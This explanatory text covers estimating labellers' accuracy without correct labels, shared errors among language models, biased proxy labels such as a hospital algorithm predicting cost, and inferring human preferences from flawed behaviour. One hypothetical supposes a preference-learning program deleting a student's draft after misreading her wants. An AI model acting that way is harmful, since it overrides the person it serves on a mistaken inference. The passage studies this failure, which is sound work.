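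### Working out accuracy from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate labellers' error rates without knowing the correct labels. In their model, each labeller has its own error rates (a transition matrix), and the labellers' errors are conditionally independent given the correct label. A program searches for the error rates and class shares that make the observed combinations of labels most probable.

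A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose half the texts are toxic, and three models, A, B and C, label them with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each is equally accurate on toxic and harmless texts. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, they agree with probability

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

If c = 2a − 1 measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds chance, this simplifies to

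2 × agreement − 1 = c₁c₂.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Researchers can observe all of these numbers. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only A:

c_A² = (0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64, and so c_A = 0.8.

Then c_B is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and c_C is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, which recovers the accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The value c_A = −0.8 also fits, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the two classes swapped. To rule this out, researchers must assume that at least one particular model does better than chance.

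One labeller by itself is never enough to estimate its accuracy. In this example, it flags half the texts however accurate it is. With two labellers, there are two unknown accuracies but only one agreement rate. Agreement of 74 per cent fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but also 1 and 0.74, or about 0.85 for both. Two labellers can be enough with extra information, such as groups of texts that contain different proportions of toxic texts.

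With three models, the seven unknowns are the toxic share of the texts and each model's error rates on toxic and harmless texts. The models' labels for a text can form eight combinations, whose frequencies add up to 1, so there are also seven independent frequencies.

#### Kruskal's uniqueness condition

Equal numbers of unknowns and observations do not guarantee a unique solution. The mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved a condition in 1977 that does. For each labeller, draw up a table with one column per true class, which lists how often the labeller gives each label to texts of that class. The table's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If K classes all occur and three labellers' errors are conditionally independent, the solution is unique, apart from the names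 of the classes, when

k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2K + 2.

With two classes, the ranks must add up to at least 6. A labeller that does better or worse than chance has two different columns and a rank of 2, so three such labellers just meet the condition. If one of them guesses instead, its two columns are identical and its rank is 1, so the total is only 5. In the example, c_C would then be zero and the formula for A would become 0/0. With three classes, the ranks must add up to at least 8, so three labellers that answer only yes or no cannot meet the condition.

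Some texts' correct labels remain uncertain even when the models' accuracies are known. If A labels a text toxic while B and C label it harmless, the odds that it is toxic are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or 27 to 28. The recovered error rates are more useful for correcting totals and averages than for labelling individual texts.

### When the labellers share a mistake

Suppose that B and C learned from some of the same data. Both are now wrong on 12 per cent of the texts, instead of the 6 per cent that independence would produce. Their individual accuracies have not changed, and A's errors are still independent of theirs. But B and C now agree on 74 per cent of the texts instead of 62, and the calculation gives different answers:

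| Model | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The calculation counts the extra agreement as accuracy, so B now appears to be the best model. These incorrect accuracy estimates exactly reproduce the frequency of every combination of labels, so no check on these labels could reveal the error.

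If all the models share a mistake, the method treats it as correct. Suppose all three misread the same tenth of the texts and otherwise make independent errors as before. The method would again estimate accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent, but these would measure agreement with labels that include the shared misreading. The true accuracies would be 82, 74 and 66 per cent. Adding more models with the same misreading would not help, just as repeating a diet questionnaire does not remove a person's persistent bias.

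Real models share mistakes. Yue and Vance tested seven models, each set to flag as many comments as the crowd did. All seven flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as harmless comments with none.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports labels from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 for 1,000 texts, of which experts had judged 65 per cent to be toxic. The three models all missed the same 14.2 per cent of the toxic texts. Given each model's error rate, that share would have been only about 4.5 per cent if their errors were independent. Fitting the Dawid–Skene model to the published frequencies gives a toxic share of about 51 per cent, far below the experts' 65 per cent. It also implies that GPT-4 caught about 97 per cent of the toxic texts, when it caught 79.5 per cent. The fit overstates the language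 models' accuracy because it counts the texts that all three missed as harmless.

Another option is to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a case in which many judges give the same answer, whether yes or no, when the correct answer is yes, but split more evenly when it is no. A lopsided vote in either direction then indicates yes, although a majority vote would often be wrong. Researchers can use this pattern only if they already know that the judges behave this way.

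### Correcting for errors that depend on the text

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) weakens the independence assumption. The models may share sources of error, as long as their errors are independent among texts with the same correct label and the same recorded features. These features include the other variables in the researchers' analysis, and can also include length, difficulty or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises a text's content.

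The method, published in August 2026, has four steps:

1. Fit a version of the Dawid–Skene model in which error rates vary with the features. For each model, this gives the probability t of flagging a text that belongs to the category and the probability f of flagging one that does not.
2. Turn each label X, which is 1 or 0, into a corrected value M = (X − f)/(t − f).
3. Combine the values from three models into H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃.
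4. Run the analysis with each text counted as a member of the category with weight H and as a non-member with weight 1 − H.

If t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125. For texts in the category, the average is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and for other texts it is 0. These averages are correct even though individual values can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability.

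One model's corrected values would be enough if researchers knew t and f exactly. The combination in step 3 makes the result less sensitive to mistakes in estimating them. If M averages 1 + e instead of 1 for all three models, then H averages

3(1 + e)² − 2(1 + e)³ = 1 − 3e² − 2e³.

A 10 per cent error in each M therefore becomes an error of about 3 per cent in H, and a 1 per cent error becomes 0.03 per cent. This calculation relies on independence, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only in that case. With more than three models, the method averages over all pairs and triples.

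The right features could deal with a bias like Haiku's. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the false rise disappeared. But the method also requires that texts with the same features include some inside the category and some outside it. Features that described each text completely would determine its correct label, leaving no mixture to separate. Researchers need features that capture the models' shared difficulties without determining the correct label.

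#### Testing the independence assumption

With three language models, the seven unknowns can usually fit the seven observed frequencies perfectly, so the data provide no test of the statistical model. A fourth language model raises the number of independent frequencies to 15 but the unknowns only to nine, so researchers can check whether the fitted statistical model reproduces the remaining patterns. They can also repeat the analysis with different sets of three language models and see whether the results agree.

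Egami and Shin warn that passing these tests does not prove independence. If every model shared the same misreading, their labels would still pass all the tests, because the labels would be independent given that misreading. Egami and Shin therefore recommend choosing models that are likely to fail in different ways. Researchers can treat several models from one company as a single labeller, which allows any dependence within the group, or add human labellers who have not seen the models' labels.

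#### Results on advertisements and complaints

The first test was a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements on Facebook and television. The target was a regression coefficient of 1.314 for the difference in promotional tone between the two media. The simulated labels had independent errors by design.

| Method | Average error in the coefficient | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
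|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 3 labellers | 0.186 | 1.8% |
| Egami and Shin's method, 3 labellers | 0.002 | 94.8% |
| Majority vote of 15 labellers | 0.085 | 53.8% |
| Egami and Shin's method, 15 labellers | 0.002 | 94.6% |

With 15 labellers, the method was almost as precise as an analysis of the correct labels. Extra labellers helped less as their quality fell, and adding a very poor one can make the estimate less precise.

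The second test used real model errors, which might not be independent. Researchers had studied whether Chinese officials forwarded online complaints about local wrongdoing to their superiors. Experts had labelled all 1,412 complaints, and their labels gave a coefficient of −1.039. Labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4, used one at a time, gave coefficients from −1.87 to −0.39. Egami and Shin's method combined the three and gave −0.84. Over 500 resamples, its 95 per cent intervals contained the experts' coefficient 86 per cent of the time, compared with 15 to 57 per cent for the single models.

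This is a large improvement, but the intervals were still too narrow. Two of the three models came from the GPT family, so their errors are likely to be related, and three models are too few to test for this.

### Checking a model's confidence with unreliable labels

The recovered error rates can also help researchers judge a model's stated probabilities. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 90 per cent of the texts that it rates as 90 per cent likely to be toxic really are toxic. Suppose a model is calibrated, but human annotators miss 20 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones. They will flag only 72.5 per cent of the texts that the model rates at 90 per cent, so the model will look overconfident, and adjusting it to match the annotators would make it miscalibrated.

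In October 2026, Hanada and Futami corrected for this by estimating each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement and applying the same formula for M. In one test, a model predicted people's incomes from census data, and its probabilities were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average. Adjusting it to simulated noisy labels increased the error to 9.2 points, while adjusting it to the corrected labels reduced it to 0.8. The correction did not always help, and one type of adjustment made the error worse on a medical dataset.

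They also used real human labels for small pictures of animals and vehicles. Adjusting a model to the uncorrected labels reduced its apparent error from 2.8 points to 0.5 but increased its error on the reference labels. With the correction, the apparent error rose and the error on the reference labels fell. The method assumes that annotators' error rates do not depend on the model's score, which may be wrong if the same examples are difficult for both the annotators and the model.

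### Using a few correct labels

Researchers who can afford some correct labels don't need to assume independence. *Prediction-powered inference* has a model label every text, and experts label a random sample. For a share or an average, the estimate is

average of all the model's labels + average of (correct label − model's label) in the sample.

The second term estimates the model's systematic error, whatever its cause. Suppose half of a very large collection of texts belongs to a category, and a model labels 90 per cent of them correctly, with as many false positives as false negatives. With 500 expert labels, the estimate is typically off by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 using the expert labels alone. Matching this precision without the model would take 1,250 expert labels. A poor model could add more noise than it removes, so a later version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given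 to the model's labels.

*Design-based supervised learning*, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies the same idea to regressions and other analyses. Researchers may check some kinds of text more often than others, and the method weights each checked text by one divided by its probability of selection. Researchers must know this probability for every text, and it must never be zero. On the Chinese complaints, 500 expert labels produced an estimate of −1.28, and the intervals contained the experts' figure 98 per cent of the time.

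*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that replacing the model's labels with correct ones where they exist is not enough to remove the bias. If experts check a random 1 per cent of the texts, about 99 per cent of the bias remains.

Very small samples can also give misleadingly narrow intervals. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that, with only 25 correct labels, the intervals from design-based supervised learning contained the true value more than 86 per cent of the time on all 17 tasks. In Yue and Vance's simulated audits, the worst-case figure was 79 per cent for the same method and 55 per cent for PPI++. Some trends depend heavily on a few comments that a small random sample seldom includes. Yue and Vance's method selects comments for checking by how much they influence the trend and how hard their labels are to predict. With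 this method, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise that appeared in Haiku's labels.

Sometimes the only correct labels come from another dataset. For instance, researchers who infer charity donors' race from their names can measure the error rates on voter records, which contain ethnicity but no donations. In *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026) simulate pairs of true and model-made labels with the measured error rates, calculate how far the errors shift a regression's result, and subtract that shift. They cite evidence that even error rates below 1 per cent can cause large biases. The correction requires error rates that also hold in the new data and are essentially unrelated to the other variables, unlike Haiku's.

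Researchers can also protect Egami and Shin's method with correct labels, by using its results as the predictions in design-based supervised learning and correcting them with expert labels for a random sample of texts. The estimate is then right on average even if the models' errors are dependent, and the models' labels can still make it more precise.

### Bounds that allow any dependence

Chen and colleagues make no assumption about how the models' errors are related. They prove that the labels alone are then consistent with any true share of toxic texts from 0 to 100 per cent, however many models researchers use, because the labels might be unrelated to the truth. This holds even if researchers assume that models flag toxic texts at least as often as harmless ones, since the models could still flag both equally often.

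Evidence about the models' accuracy narrows the range. Suppose a model flags a share m of the texts, catches at least a share s of the toxic ones, and leaves at least a share h of the harmless ones unflagged. Then the true share θ satisfies

(m + h − 1)/h ≤ θ ≤ m/s.

GPT-4 flagged 56.2 per cent of the 1,000 texts. If its measured rates of 79.5 and 87.1 per cent are treated as minimums, the toxic share lies between 49.7 and 70.7 per cent. The lower limit applies if GPT-4 misses no toxic text, and the upper limit applies if every text it flags is toxic. Treating the two rates as exact would give a single figure, the correct 65 per cent. The range is wider because it allows for GPT-4 being more accurate than the minimums. Allowing for random error in the measured rates widens it further, to between 46.8 and 74.4 per cent.

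The range also depends on which records researchers keep. If they store only the number of models that flagged each text, they cannot give more weight to GPT-4, the most accurate of the three, and the range widens to between 34.8 and 73.1 per cent. Only these counts survive for a larger collection of 28,194 texts. Researchers can infer from them that at least 55 per cent of the texts are toxic, but cannot infer an upper limit.

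## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The language models in the previous section mislabeled some texts, but even accurate labels can mislead if they record something other than what the designers want to know. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The target was each patient's need for care, but the algorithm predicted its cost as a proxy. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

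### Equal scores, unequal illness

The extra care came from programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide who needs them most. Such algorithms assess about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its data included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs qualified automatically for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for other patients above the 55th percentile.

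Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Outsiders rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs, predictions and training objective together. With these data, the researchers could compare the same scores with both cost and health.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

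The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase indicates the size of the problem, but a real algorithm would probably achieve a smaller one, because the simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions in the following year, which no algorithm could know in advance.

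### Why accurate predictions did not help

The algorithm predicted cost, its proxy for illness, well. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulty travelling to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

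Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each condition of a white patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $8,000, so an algorithm that predicts cost perfectly ranks them equally. More data would not change this ranking. Leaving out race would not change it either, because past spending is an input and already reflects the difference.

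Developers usually test a model on patients they kept out of training. In this example, the test would compare predicted costs with actual costs and find no error, because the test labels have the same shortfall as the training labels. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls this the "biased ruler" effect. It compares flawed labels with more trustworthy ones for software that outlines anatomy in medical images, and shows that testing against the flawed labels gives a wrong measure of how much the software's accuracy differs between age groups.

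The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect because it comes from diagnosis codes. If doctors diagnosed Black patients less often, the real gap in health would be larger than reported. The blood pressure readings and laboratory results make it unlikely that coding habits created the gap.

### Predicting other quantities

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different quantity. For each algorithm, the table describes the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predictions.

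| Predicted quantity | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these choices, since each algorithm predicts all the outcomes reasonably well. But the share of Black patients almost doubles between the first row and the last.

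Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen the patients predicted to have the most conditions at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The developers could therefore remove most of this gap by changing only the label. However, this is not an independent test of the new label, because the combination includes a prediction of health that is similar to the count of chronic conditions used to measure success.

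*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* proposes a measure, AEquity, for comparing candidate labels before deployment. AEquity showed a clear difference between the Black and white patients marked as high-risk by a cost label, but no significant difference when the label was chronic conditions. Designers can use such a measure to spot a possible problem with a label, but similarity between the selected groups does not prove that the label measures need.

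### Learning from patients' pain

Obermeyer and his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan later took part in a study of knee pain that used a label from patients themselves. Doctors grade arthritis on X-rays with a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the scale misses.

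The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict how much pain each patient reported. On X-rays from patients not in the training data, the network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent of the difference in pain between Black patients and the rest, compared with 9 per cent for the doctors' grades. A network trained to imitate the grades would have learned to reproduce their omissions.

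Reported pain is also a proxy for damage, since it depends on stress and mood. But the network was given only X-rays, so it could not learn causes of pain that don't show up on them. It might have recognised patients' race from the X-rays and predicted more pain for Black patients. A network trained without any Black patients had little chance to learn this shortcut but still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the difference as the grades did. Networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size averaged 4.9 times. Some of the improvement must come from real signs of damage, though the researchers could not determine which. The network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 per cent for the grades.

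### Repairs that assume the groups are alike

Designers who have no better label can instead make an assumption about how groups compare. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness rule. One such rule is *demographic parity*, under which the same share of every group is positive. They also assume that the labellers stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed. Under demographic parity, this means that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by a fixed factor in each group. Their method has four steps:

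1. Train a classifier on the recorded labels.
2. Compare the share of positive predictions in each group with the overall share.
3. If a group has too few, give more weight to its positive examples and less to its negative ones.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the shares match.

The researchers tested this by changing a random fifth of the labels in a set of handwritten digits to "2". An ordinary classifier trained on these labels was 88.2 per cent accurate. Reweighting raised this to 96.2 per cent, close to the 97.9 per cent achieved with correct labels. The reweighting relied on a fact the researchers had supplied, that a tenth of the digits should be 2s.

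On data about criminal reoffending, the method almost eliminated the difference between groups in positive predictions, but the error rate rose from 31.5 to 35.4 per cent. That rate counts disagreements with the recorded labels, which the method assumes are biased, so the increase could mean either that the classifier had become worse or that it had stopped reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

#### When the groups really differ

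Suppose 40 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B have a recorded diagnosis of a disease. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives a formula for the weight on group B's diagnosed cases that makes the two shares equal. The weight here is 2, because counting each of those cases twice gives 50 cases for every 75 people without a diagnosis, or 40 per cent.

In group B, 40 per cent of the patients with a certain symptom have a recorded diagnosis. After reweighting, the model estimates their risk as 80/140, or 57 per cent, and classifies them as ill. If doctors miss three eighths of group B's cases at random, 64 per cent of these patients are ill and the classification is right. But if group B is simply younger and the records are correct, only 40 per cent are ill, and reweighting has made a correct classification wrong. The records are the same in both cases, so by the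 shift argument we cannot tell from them whether reweighting is helping.

Even when the groups are alike, the repaired estimate is 57 per cent rather than 64, because random misses do not multiply the odds by a fixed factor. Blum and Stangl warn that a reweighting formula works only for the exact kind of bias it assumes. In one of their examples, a quarter of group B is truly positive, but labellers mark half of these people as negative, and two thirds of the true negatives are missing from the data. A quarter of the remaining labels are still positive, so the share of positives looks correct and reweighting changes nothing.

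#### Requiring equal detection rates

Blum and Stangl get better results from a rule called *equal opportunity*, which requires a classifier to identify the same share of positive cases in each group. Suppose a symptom is equally common in both groups, and 90 per cent of people with it are ill, compared with 10 per cent of people without it. Doctors record every case in group A but miss 60 per cent in group B. Only 36 per cent of people in group B with the symptom then have a diagnosis, so an ordinary classifier would label everyone in the group healthy.

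Under the rule, a classifier that missed all of group B's cases would also have to miss all of group A's, which would cause too many errors in the larger group. Doctors miss cases at random, so the recorded cases are a fair sample of the real ones, and the best classifier still satisfies the rule on the flawed records. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong for fewer than a third of people, the rule recovers that classifier no matter how many cases doctors miss, unless they miss all of them.

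The guarantee also assumes that the best classifier flags the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both. Suppose instead that half of group A and a tenth of group B have the symptom. Even with perfect records, the best classifier catches 90 per cent of the cases in group A but 50 per cent in group B, where half the cases occur without the symptom. To catch the same share in both groups, it would have to either flag four fifths of the people in group B without the symptom, nine tenths of whom are healthy, or miss more cases in group A.

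*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the guarantee to any data distribution, but the best classifier must still satisfy the rule. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) points out that repairs to the training objective need strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels. It cites evidence that removing certain inputs can also bring predictions closer to the true label. For example, if distance from a clinic affected spending but not illness, a model that predicted cost might rank patients' needs better if distance were not an input.

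### Outcomes that exist only for some people

The hospital had a cost for every patient. In many other datasets, an outcome is recorded only if someone decided to test or treat the person. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Doctors test the 30 who look pale and find anaemia in 15. Of the 70 they don't test, seven have it. The true share is 22 per cent, but a model trained only on the tested patients would estimate 50 per cent, and one that counted untested patients as healthy would estimate 15 per cent. If the records noted who looked pale and doctors also tested some patients who didn't, designers could correct the estimate with the same weighting as in design-based supervised learning.

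#### Outcomes that nobody can observe

After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors and families may decide to withdraw life support. A death after withdrawal does not show whether continued treatment would have worked. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cohort of 2,497 patients in which this kind of uncertainty affected 1,429. Some model designers have counted all such deaths as failures to recover. Their models largely learn to predict when doctors stopped treatment, and if doctors then follow the predictions, they can become self-fulfilling.

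Three to five experts estimated the chance of recovery for each of the 1,429 patients. Shen and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy on the known outcomes could give quite different probabilities for these patients. When they trained their own model to match the experts' estimates more closely, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts' estimates cannot show which model is right, because the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment.

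#### Testing everyone

Researchers can avoid selective labels by testing people whether or not a doctor thinks they need the test. UK Biobank, a large British health study, did this by testing participants' blood when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants.

| Blood test result in the range for | No earlier record of the condition | Of these, recorded within five years |
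|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% |

Lack of testing was only part of the reason. When participants later had an abnormal result from their own doctor, only 37 per cent of those with kidney results in the disease range and 38 per cent of those with anaemia had a diagnosis or relevant prescription on record within a year.

Among participants with no earlier record of anaemia, doctors recorded 54 per cent of the most severe cases within five years but only 23 per cent of the mildest. So the misses were not random within a group, which violates an assumption of Blum and Stangl's guarantee. Unexpectedly, doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white participants than in white ones, by 14 percentage points, and more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived. Severity did not explain these differences.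 A correction that assumed doctors were overlooking disadvantaged patients would have made the labels worse.

Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a test. When each model selected the highest-scoring tenth of people, those trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer people with disease-range results than those trained on the blood tests. For anaemia, a developer who chose the model that best predicted later diagnoses would have picked the one that was worst at detecting low haemoglobin at enrolment.

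A single blood test is a flawed reference, as are many references in nutrition research. Some participants with low haemoglobin had a repeat test some years later and still had no record of anaemia by then. Only 26 per cent of them still had low haemoglobin. Doctors may have been right not to record some borderline results.

### Whether a true target exists

All these methods assume a correct answer exists to be recovered. In *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, Yang (2026) proposes assuming instead that the true target does not objectively exist. Under what Yang calls *democratic supervision*, experts, programmers and lay people all supply labels, and no group's labels override the others'. Each label counts as a partial description, and the model learns from several at once. Yang applies the method to finding bicycle lanes in street photographs, using labels from people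 who treat themselves as non-experts.

This example shows a weakness in the argument, because a target may exist even if the labellers do not know it. The city that painted the bicycle lanes, for instance, knows where they are. Yang allows designers to adopt the assumption even when a target physically exists, so it is more a working method than a claim about the world.

Health is a better example for Yang, because there may be no correct answer to whether a patient with severe diabetes is sicker than one with both heart failure and depression. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that health has no single, precise measure, but they conclude that designers should choose the label carefully. Shen and colleagues similarly describe the balance between known outcomes and experts' estimates as "an explicit design choice".

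A hospital can choose its target openly. For example, it could state that its programme exists to stop chronic conditions from getting worse, predict flare-ups of those conditions, and publish who would qualify under this label and under the alternatives. Critics could then dispute either the purpose or the measure. Without a chosen target, it is hard to say why predicting cost was a mistake, since cost is also a partial description of health. Combining more descriptions would not necessarily correct the error, because insurers' payments, doctors' referrals and appointment counts all fall when ill people cannot get care.

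## Inferring what people want from flawed choices and ratings

A hospital can choose what its algorithm should predict, but the designers of an assistant for a particular person have to find out what that person wants. They usually infer it from what the person does or which of the assistant's outputs the person approves of. The target is the person's preferences, and the degradation process is whatever makes people choose or approve of things they do not want, such as temptation, miscalculation or missing information.

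### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, and a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function from someone's behaviour. If a driver always takes the coast road although the motorway is ten minutes faster, the program might infer that the view is worth at least ten minutes to the driver.

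Inferring what people want from their choices requires an assumption about how they turn goals into actions. Many methods assume *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people make random mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. The probability of choosing an option with value V is proportional to e^V, so if someone chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, A must be worth about one unit more than B.

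Systematic mistakes violate the assumption that people err at random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A program that allows only for random mistakes cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish even later. A program that wrongly assumed the student overvalues immediate pleasure could do worse. It might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

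### Three explanations of one choice

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the rule that turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

Suppose Nadia is offered cake or fruit and takes the cake. At least three explanations fit:

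| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of fruit | Nadia's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 | 0 | take whatever has the highest value |
| Reversed planner | −1 | 0 | take whatever has the lowest value |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | take the cake, whatever the values |

An assistant should offer Nadia more cake if the first explanation is right and hide the cake if the second is right. If the third is right, it makes no difference what the assistant does. It's also possible that Nadia would rather eat fruit for her health but gives in when she sees cake.

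Watching Nadia in other situations does not show which explanation is right, because each can account for everything she does. To explain her as a perfect planner, the observer assigns a value of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This is the shift argument with goals and planning in place of target and error. Reversing the sign of both her goals and her planning leaves her behaviour unchanged.

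With no assumption about the planner, every reward function fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does in this situation, there is some reward function for which its *regret* is at least half the largest possible. Regret is the gap between the best result the assistant could have achieved for the person and the result it did achieve.

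### Why preferring simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits can generate the person's behaviour, by applying the planner to the goals. A few extra instructions therefore turn the shortest explanation into a program for the behaviour.
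2. A few more instructions turn that program into any of the three explanations in the table. For the perfect planner, they would be "give 1 to whatever this program does, and 0 to anything else".
3. The three explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one.

If the shortest explanation takes a million characters and the extra instructions take 200, the explanation with a perfect planner takes at most 1,000,200. The true explanation takes at least a million, so it can be at most 200 characters shorter. Reversing both the goals and the planner in the true explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity barely helps distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

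A small difference in length could still be decisive. A common way to formalise the preference for simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so an explanation 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times more probable. If the true explanation happened to be the shortest, it could be the most probable by a wide margin. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is considerably longer, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind. An explanation that assumes a perfect planner needs none of these details, because it implies that no action is a mistake.

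### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People infer what others want every day without seriously considering that a friend might always act against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will let a machine infer what people want too.

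What we can infer about people's wants depends on what we assume about how they choose. If we assume that people usually act in their own interests, we rule out the reversed and indifferent planners, but not the perfect planner, which implies that Nadia wants to do everything she does. We could also assume that people make fewer mistakes when a choice is easy. If someone refuses to give away £100 but loses £100 on a difficult chess problem, they probably misread the problem. This assumption does not help with the cake, because that choice is easy and people get it wrong for a different reason.

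Evidence about how a person reached a decision could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her action is the same even though the two goals are opposites. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence, but would first have to know what each part of that reasoning represents.

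A person's bias can even make their preferences easier to infer, if designers already know what the bias is. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives an example in which a person near a dangerous hole can move away or risk passing it to reach one of two rewards. A rational person moves away whichever reward they prefer, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so designers can infer which one they prefer.

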